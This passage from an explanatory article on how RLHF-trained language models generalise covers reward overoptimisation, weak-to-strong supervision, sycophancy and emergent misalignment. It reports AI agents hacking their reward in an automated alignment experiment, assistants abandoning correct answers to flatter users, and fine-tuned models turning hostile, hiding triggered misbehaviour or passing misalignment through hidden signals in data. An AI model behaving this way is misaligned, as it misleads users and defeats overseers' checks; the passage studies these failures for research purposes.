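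Kirk and colleagues mention two such explanations but test neither. In older research on imitation, systems that practised in situations outside the demonstrations often generalised better than systems that only copied. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, has suggested that demonstrations can train a model to make claims that its knowledge does not support. RLHF encourages this less, because it trains the model on text the model itself generates.

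The reward model may also generalise well, as Millidge argued on the grounds that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Kirk and colleagues' reward model predicted people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles. But people agree with one another less about news summaries, so the reward model may not have become any worse at judging. Best-of-16 sampling had the same generalisation gap as SFT, and the researchers infer that the whole decline came from the SFT model that generated the candidates.

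This supports best-of-16 sampling more directly than it supports RLHF. Best-of-16 uses the reward model for every new article, while an RLHF model no longer uses it once training ends and has to rely on what it learned from scores on Reddit posts. A reward model that generalises well therefore helps RLHF but does not guarantee that the trained model will generalise too.

DPO provides a way to test whether a separate judge is worth having. It uses no reward model, but the trained model still contains an implicit one:

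implicit reward = β × log( probability of the answer after DPO / probability before )

DPO's implicit reward for an answer is β times the natural log of how many times likelier training made that answer, so an answer made four times likelier scores β × 1.39. The answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the accuracy of this method with that of ordinary reward models, using base models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On data like the training data, neither was consistently more accurate, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, it was ahead in over 90%. Across five settings where the data differed from the training data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

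The difference is small for any one judgement, but it affected later training. The researchers ran two more rounds of DPO, using one of the two reward models to label new answers. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the separate reward model. This fits with Dang and colleagues' finding that little of DPO's gain in English carried over to languages without preference data. One likely reason is that DPO's implicit reward depends on how well the model can write each answer, whereas an ordinary reward model only has to tell good answers from bad ones.

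### Where a reward model stops helping

A reward model can help only if it can predict which responses people prefer. A reward model built on the smallest OPT model, using the same method as Kirk and colleagues' main results, predicted people's choices only 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Best-of-n sampling outperformed SFT only in models with more than 350 million parameters.

A capable reward model also needs suitable training data. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much worse an RLHF model can do on new data than on its training data. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves it. The proof uses algorithmic stability, a measure of how much the trained model would change if one training example changed. Unlike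 earlier theory that dealt with the reward model alone, the proof covers the whole RLHF process, including models trained by gradient ascent, the step-by-step adjustment used in practice.

The proof assumes that the reward model is linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. It also assumes feature coverage, which roughly means that the training examples vary enough in every feature that matters. Stability bounds of this sort normally concern new examples from the same source as the training data. The result therefore helps explain why InstructGPT did well with new customers, but not why a model trained on Reddit posts can summarise the news.

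Even if the prompts never change, reinforcement learning can lead a model to produce answers that the reward model's training data doesn't cover. As training continues, the model's answers become less like the ones people compared. The reward model's errors then matter more, and reward hacking becomes more likely.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for human taste. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then trained language models against the smaller ones. The score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while the true reward, as judged by the large one, rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted this curve:

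true reward = d × (α − β × log d), where d = √KL

KL is again the divergence from the starting model, whose own reward counts as zero. The numbers α and β are fitted to each experiment, and this β is unrelated to the one that sets the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast the true reward improves at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors build up. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve gives these values:

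| KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 |

The true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4. By a divergence of 64, the model is worse than it was before RLHF, even though its score from the reward model is the highest yet. The peak comes where log d equals α/β − 1, so a more accurate reward model moves the peak much further out. With a β of 0.25 instead of 0.5, it would come at a KL divergence of about 400.

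Choosing the best of 16 answers moves a model by a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, so best-of-16 sampling is much less exposed to this problem than long reinforcement learning. That may be one reason best-of-16 beat RLHF on summaries, though Kirk and colleagues did not establish why, and RLHF did better at following instructions.

### The dispute over memorising

The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning became a larger dispute in 2025, when Chu and colleagues published *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of their tests was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Given 5, 4, 10 and 7, it could answer (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. Models trained with reinforcement learning after SFT handled the change much better than models trained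 with SFT alone.

Most of the newer work in the dispute uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, such as whether an equation equals 24. Nobody has to judge which answer is better, so this work is evidence about reinforcement learning and only indirectly about human feedback. Flattery or a confident tone can often get a bad answer a high score from a reward model, but not from a program that checks the arithmetic correctly.

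Stopping SFT earlier removes much of its apparent disadvantage. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reproduced the original result, then tested models throughout SFT instead of only at the end. Accuracy under the new card rule peaked early and then declined, even as the model kept improving under the old rule. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the accuracy lost during later SFT but rarely exceeded the early peak. It worked only when the model started out solving roughly 40% to 80% of the familiar problems. When a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, the rewards give it little to learn from.

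The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Early SFT peak | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
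| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| Average of six tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

On average, reinforcement learning recovered about 85% of what SFT had lost, but the results varied widely between tests. It raised broad knowledge above its earlier peak but did almost nothing for instruction following, the skill InstructGPT's developers cared about most. In a smaller version of the model, with 3 billion parameters, it recovered only about 36% of the loss.

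Developers also cannot easily tell when to stop training early if they do not know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Jin and colleagues found the peak by testing on unfamiliar inputs. The usual warning sign, a rising error on held-out examples of the familiar kind, never appeared.

The other reply is that SFT generalises poorly because of the training prompts. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they trained models with the commands up, down, left and right, then told them to use numbers or letters instead. As SFT continued, success with the new commands usually rose briefly and then fell to almost zero.

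To find out why, the researchers built a fake version of each test that stated the new rule but still scored answers by the old one. In Sokoban, the models did about as well on the fake version as on the original task. They could still solve the puzzles, but they had learned to ignore the instructions, which had been identical in every training example. This resembles CoinRun, where the coin's position never varied in training and the agent learned to run to the wall.

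The researchers also used a similar remedy, replacing the four commands with random words in each example and stating in the prompt what each word meant. Success with unfamiliar commands improved greatly, performance on the original task changed little, and scores on the fake version collapsed. Much of the failure therefore came from the data rather than from imitation itself.

Varied prompts alone did not enable the model to solve harder puzzles, such as those with larger grids or five cards instead of four. For those, the researchers added demonstrations that included the reasoning behind each answer, and they report that the combination matched or beat reinforcement learning on both tasks. But the demonstrations were the correct answers of a model they had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement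 learning, which is useful and probably cheaper for later models, but not that developers could have done without reinforcement learning.

These replies also raise a question about Kirk and colleagues' comparison. They selected their summarisation models using Reddit posts, as a developer without news data would have to, so their SFT model may already have been past its best on news. But they went through the training data only once and left 80% of the model's layers unchanged, which probably limited how much it could forget. The objection applies less to the best-of-16 result, because it used the same SFT model, and letting a reward model choose among that model's summaries still improved them on news articles.

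## Strong models trained on weak or easy supervision

In the experiments so far, people could usually tell a good answer from a bad one. But if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, a reviewer cannot reliably judge whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Developers can then train on flawed judgements, or train only on easier cases and hope that the training carries over to harder ones. Either way, the model might be limited to the ability of its judges, or it might exceed it.

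### A small model in place of the human judge

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike, studied flawed human judgements by using a small language model in place of people (2023). They first fine-tuned the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest.

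Their main measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the larger model when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or one half. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Because PGR is a ratio, it does not show how large the gap between supervisor and ceiling was, and scores of 60%, 61% and 62% would also give one half.

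The student can do better than its labels because it has already acquired much of the ability it needs in pre-training. The labels mainly have to indicate which task to do, and they can do that even when some are wrong.

### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered more, which is encouraging because the difference in ability between models and the people judging them will probably grow.

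In chess, the models had to find the best next move in a puzzle. Students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Larger students recovered less of the gap, whereas on language tasks they recovered more. Some students did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. That model could already play reasonably well because its pre-training data included games between strong players.

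The third task is the most relevant to RLHF. The student had to learn which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, using a smaller reward model's choices as labels. It usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. If the small reward model predicted people's choices 60% of the time and the ceiling was 70%, a student with a PGR of 10% would reach 61%. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF without further work will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They did not train a language model against these reward models, so they did not measure how much worse reward hacking would make the results.

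They also did not know why the results were so much worse for reward modelling than for the language tasks. One possible reason is that a pre-trained model may already represent whether a statement is true, whereas a contractor's preference mixes accuracy with length, tone and taste.

Each task had a simple remedy that helped, but none worked on all three. For language tasks, the researchers trained the student partly on its own answers. At full strength, the training target for the largest students was one quarter the supervisor's label and three quarters the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. If the supervisor gives a 30% probability that an answer is correct and the student leans towards "correct", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training strengthens the student's disagreement with the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised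 the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method can only help if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

In chess, going in small steps helped, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, good and bad answers alike, without showing it any preferences. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping the training at the best moment raised it to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required correct labels.

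### Reward models trained on easy problems

Developers who can judge only easy cases can avoid wrong labels by training on those cases alone. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* with MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained their models with solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, but only the questions at levels 4 and 5. They trained reward models to judge a solution's steps and final answer, then used them to choose among many solutions from another model.

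The best selection method was a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while two give 15 and score 0.7 each. A plain majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.4 to 0.6. Choosing among 1,024 solutions to each problem, a model with 34 billion parameters got 52.5% of 500 test problems right. A plain vote among 256 solutions got at most 46.0%, though having fewer solutions may explain part of the gap. The weighted vote's advantage was larger on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

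Reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model helped much less with hard problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved on its first attempt. The researchers used two sets of training solutions: PRM800K, in which people had judged each step, and MetaMath, for which they used automatic judgements.

| Training solutions | Stage | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
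|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | After SFT | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| PRM800K | After reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath | After SFT | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath | After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The test contained about 260 hard problems, so reinforcement learning added only about seven correct answers on them in one case and three in the other. The MetaMath model solved 34.0% of all the problems, slightly more than the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on every level, but most of its improvement came from easy problems. Supervision on hard problems would not necessarily have worked better, since the PRM800K model solved only 10.7% of the hard test problems when it was instead rewarded for correct final answers at every level.

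As with the summaries of news articles, the reward model was still useful for choosing among another model's answers to unfamiliar inputs. Sun and colleagues saw the same in programming. When a reward model trained on introductory exercises chose the best of a 34-billion-parameter model's 16 attempts at each interview-level problem, the share of problems solved completely rose from 6.0% to 10.7%.

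### How far easy examples reach

A reward model is not always necessary. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mostly used Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and gave it a few solved examples in the prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

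supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

The measure compares the strong model's accuracy on hard questions when it is given easy examples, hard examples or no examples. Its baseline is the strong model with no examples, whereas the baseline for performance gap recovered (PGR) is a weaker model. Across four sets of questions on science, general knowledge and arithmetic, easy examples usually produced 70% to 100% of the accuracy gain that hard examples did.

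Larger jumps in difficulty worked less well. On college science and mathematics questions, the figure was 74% when the examples came from eighth-grade science and 57% when they came from third-grade science. Ten third-grade questions cannot teach a model college physics, and Hase and colleagues think the examples brought out knowledge the model already had.

Other tests have been less favourable. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than without training, and sometimes slightly worse. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) graded the difficulty of questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them. They found that neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent improvements at all levels, and that generalisation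 between levels was often limited.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps, while Kordi and colleagues deliberately left human opinions out. The human measures are more relevant to supervision, which depends on what people can judge.

The training method probably matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small graph problems improved performance on larger ones with every method tested except plain SFT, and that a form of reinforcement learning did best. Transferring a procedure to a different format was harder than transferring it to larger problems in the same format.

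### Copying the supervisor

A student that fits its labels perfectly will reproduce its supervisor's mistakes, and ordinary training with unlimited data should produce such a student. The students in the weak-to-strong experiments agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a mistake on at least 10%. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data.

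Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them. This may not hold when people are the supervisors, because pre-training on human writing gives a model a lot of practice at predicting what people will say but little at predicting the errors of small language models.

Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the type of error. In one experiment, they set up the models so that the student could reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly, and the student hardly improved on them. When they replaced the errors with the same number of random ones, the student did much better than its labels. Random errors largely cancel out because they follow no rule the student could learn. But if the labels are wrong on all the longest questions, the student can quickly learn that pattern.

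People's errors are often systematic in this way, such as preferring a confident answer to a correct one, and more judgements from the same people will not correct them. Later theory also finds that the supervisor limits the student. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the supervisor has to be accurate on new examples and well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, and the student must not train for too long on the supervisor's labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves under certain assumptions that the student improves at first and then reaches a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

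### Answers already in the pre-training data

The student model may also have seen the answers during pre-training. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pre-training data contained science questions like those in one of their tests. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had memorised the test questions. People had written about all these tasks, so the models had seen human-level performance in pre-training. A superhuman model may have abilities that don't appear in any human text, and these could be harder to bring out.

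To test this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two image models that had learned from pictures without labels. One model reached 60.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, so they recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and their ceilings. Weak labels can therefore bring out an ability that the student never saw demonstrated. But recognising objects in photographs is far from superhuman, and this was one small experiment.

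Yao and colleagues also conclude that pre-training is essential. In their theory, a student can overtake its supervisor if pre-training has already brought it close enough to a good solution. The objection therefore identifies a condition for weak supervision to work, more than a flaw in the experiments. Good results on familiar subjects also provide little evidence about abilities that pre-training barely covers.

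### Tasks without clear right answers

Small models don make quite the same mistakes as people. Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models, but they used only models as supervisors in their own experiments. Nearly all the tests above also had known right answers, which researchers need to measure success. People who supervise a superhuman model will often have no such answers, especially for tasks that call for judgement, such as deciding which research idea is worth pursuing.

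Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported in January 2026 that this remained unsolved. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post otherwise optimistic about aligning current models, he wrote that "we haven't really made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks", where "fuzzy" means lacking a clear right answer. His team had devoted much of its 2025 human oversight research to improving supervision of fuzzy tasks. They did not know why this had failed, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for did not benefit from reasoning, so methods that rely on reasoning had little to add.

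He still thinks AI systems can take over much of alignment research, because people can understand the work of a system about as capable as themselves. One reader objected that closely related models tend to make the same mistakes, so they cannot correct one another as independent scientists do. These mistakes would also be hard to isolate, since even routine coding involves many small judgements, such as what to plot and which results to mention.

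Leike noted that research on weak-to-strong generalisation is itself easy to score with performance gap recovered (PGR). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment that relied on this. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Claude agents then worked for five more days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% on a chat dataset for about $18,000.

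This is far above the 10% that Burns and colleagues usually got for reward models, though the models and data were different. The agents could also submit their work to an evaluation server. Calculating PGR requires correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have. In its technical report, Anthropic says that the agents hacked their reward in ways it had not anticipated, and that the main difficulty is now designing tests that agents can improve on without overfitting. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then vanished in production.

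## Narrow training that spreads misbehaviour

Training can change a model's behaviour far beyond the training examples in ways the developers didn't want. In CoinRun, the agent carried both its skills and its mistaken goal over to new levels. A language model trained as an assistant can learn to please people at the expense of accuracy, and one that learns a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also misbehave in areas the training never covered.

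### Sycophancy in preference data

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to have written it.

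To test whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from those features. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices. But no single feature changed the probability that people would choose an answer by more than about 6%, and people also tended to favour truthful answers.

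The conflict between agreement and truth was clearer when the researchers tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

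Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to choose the best of several answers, two of the three forms they measured decreased. They therefore describe human preferences as one cause among several.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first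 explanation, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Changing how developers weight their reward signals can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65, and reinforcement learning will then favour flattery wherever the same pattern holds.

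OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company called its explanation an early assessment. Because it had changed several things at once, outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. If OpenAI's account is right, the training generalised well enough, but the training signal partly rewarded the wrong thing.

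### How much of the blame belongs to preferences

Two later studies give preference data a smaller role. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from appropriate agreement, such as agreeing with a user who is right. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators from five countries.

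When the user is wrong, people's preferences vary widely, which the averages don't show. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe how a model could learn from sensible judgements that agreement itself earns reward. If users are mostly right in the training data, people will often prefer answers that agree with the user. Correctness and agreement would then coincide in training, much as the coin and the wall did.

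In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through every stage of training. The table averages their results across the models. The three tests measure, in order, how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, adopts the user's opinion, and protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

| Test | After pre-training | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
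|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Adopts the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the increase in the second and third tests came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for the causes in pre-training and SFT data as well.

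This is good evidence against blaming preference training alone, but weaker evidence about RLHF. The three models learned from fixed pairs of answers. Two of them were trained with DPO, which generalised less well than online training in Dang and colleagues' experiments. Developers also often use existing models to write SFT examples. If RLHF had made those models sycophantic, SFT could pass the sycophancy on.

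### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Sycophancy is at least close to what the training rewarded, but in emergent misalignment, narrow training leads to quite different misbehaviour. The best-known demonstration is by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the journal version of work first released in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user.

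The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another copy of GPT-4o to score how harmful each answer was, and discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including hostility to humans, praise for extremist ideology and harmful advice, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

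These rates come from a few questions chosen to bring out such behaviour, so they do not measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The contrast with the original model is still striking, because the training data contained nothing about ruling the world or harming people.

Models trained in the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself to cause the misalignment. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code become broadly misaligned when the user in the examples explicitly asked for it for a harmless purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the intention the examples imply. An assistant that supplies flawed code for a class is being helpful, but one that gives it to an unsuspecting user seems to wish that user harm.

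The third comparison was with models that had learned to comply with harmful requests. These models did what malicious users asked but were not broadly misaligned on ordinary questions. The models trained on insecure code were broadly misaligned on ordinary questions but usually still refused explicit requests for harm, so a safety test that only checks refusals could miss the problem.

### Format, other data and remedies

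A test in the wrong format can also miss the misalignment. When Betley and colleagues asked models to answer the same questions in Python code, the misalignment rate rose in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected in ordinary conversation. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. Good answers in chat are weak evidence that such a model will behave well elsewhere.

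Other kinds of training data can have the same effect as insecure code. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. They also cite Taylor and colleagues (2025), who found that models that had learned to exploit the scoring of harmless tasks, a behaviour called reward hacking, became misaligned more broadly. This is a particular worry for reinforcement learning, because a developer who overlooks a flaw in the scoring may reward cheating.

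In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, which often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions were formatted like the training data.

Removing the suspicious numbers is not enough to prevent this. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a similar experiment with a model made misaligned by training on insecure code. The researchers removed every sequence containing any number on a list of those with bad associations, but training on the rest could still cause misalignment. Developers who train one model on another's output therefore cannot rely on reading that output to find out what the new model will learn from it.

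Some remedies work. When researchers mixed good examples with bad ones, the model became misaligned only if at least 75% of the code was insecure. Further training on a small number of good examples also reduced misalignment substantially, even when they came from another field. Stopping the original training early looks less promising, because in an open model with 32 billion parameters, misalignment began to increase steadily after about 40 training steps, while the model was still improving at the coding task.

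All these experiments used deliberately bad data, and in most of them another model had written at least part of it. In one study that used incorrect answers written by people, models also became broadly misaligned, but they became incoherent as well. It is therefore unclear how often ordinary mistakes in a company's training data would have the same effect.

### The persona account

Pre-training teaches a model to write like many kinds of people, including malicious ones. According to the persona account, fine-tuning on flawed code affects a model's answers about politics or medicine because it changes which character the model acts as. A helpful assistant would not silently give a user dangerous code, so thousands of such examples make a malicious character a better fit, and that character answers other questions maliciously too. If the users in the examples ask for flawed code to teach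 a class, a helpful character would also write it, so the training need not change the model's character.

The most direct evidence comes from inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They looked for features that made the original model misaligned when artificially increased. The most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, also responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training data and to prompts meant to give the assistant a different persona.

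Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Other researchers have found related directions in models' internal activity and reduced misalignment by suppressing them during or after training. This is causal evidence, as with Li and colleagues' neurons for toxic text. But "toxic persona" is a human interpretation of the feature, and something less like a character, such as a general tendency to produce harmful text, might have many of the same effects.

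*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training. That would explain why the damage spreads so widely, but it does not fit some of Betley and colleagues' results. A model trained to comply with harmful requests has lost much of its safety training, yet it does not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had only been pre-trained, so it had no safety training to lose. It became misaligned after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. They warn that the exact rates for this model are uncertain because its insecure code and misaligned answers were sometimes hard to tell apart. Erosion may still contribute in assistants that have had safety training, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

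The effect of format is harder for the persona account to explain. A malicious character should presumably be malicious in conversation as well as in Python, but some models showed malice only in Python. Perhaps the model learns which character to use in which setting, though that makes the account harder to test. Two findings would count against the account: misalignment spreading just as widely when researchers kept the persona feature from changing, or models becoming misaligned after being trained to write flawed code for users who had openly asked for it. The account also implies that the effects of training a model in good character should spread, which is relevant to Anthropic's work on blackmail and OpenAI's training on health conversations.

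### How rewards can select a character

Rewards could select one character over another even if the training left each character unchanged. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of several policies, where a policy is a consistent way of responding to prompts:

probability of an answer = w₁ × its probability under policy 1 + w₂ × its probability under policy 2 + …

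The weights w add up to one. In their simplified mathematical model, reinforcement learning changes only the weights. Each weight depends on an adjustable score, and training pushes that score up or down by an amount proportional to:

weight × (the policy's average reward − the whole model's average reward)

Suppose three policies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and earn average rewards of 1, 1 and 0 on the training prompts. The whole model's average reward is 0.8. Each policy's push is its weight times the difference between its reward and that average, which gives +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. Training suppresses the third policy, and the first gains on the second because it was more common to begin with. This would happen even if the first policy behaved badly on other prompts and the second behaved well, because the rewards depend only on behaviour on the training prompts.

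Barzdukas and colleagues then built such a model. They fine-tuned an open model with 1 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions as either Alice or Bob, each about half the time. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They next trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Afterwards, it answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B.

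The model still had the ability to answer the questions labelled B, but training had selected a character that refused to use it. If the labels stood for chat and tool use, a character that behaved well in chat and badly with tools could get a perfect score in preference training on chat alone. The experiment shows only that this is possible, because the researchers installed Alice and Bob deliberately. Real models may not divide so neatly into characters, and varied training prompts would give a developer more chances to penalise the bad one.

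### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI

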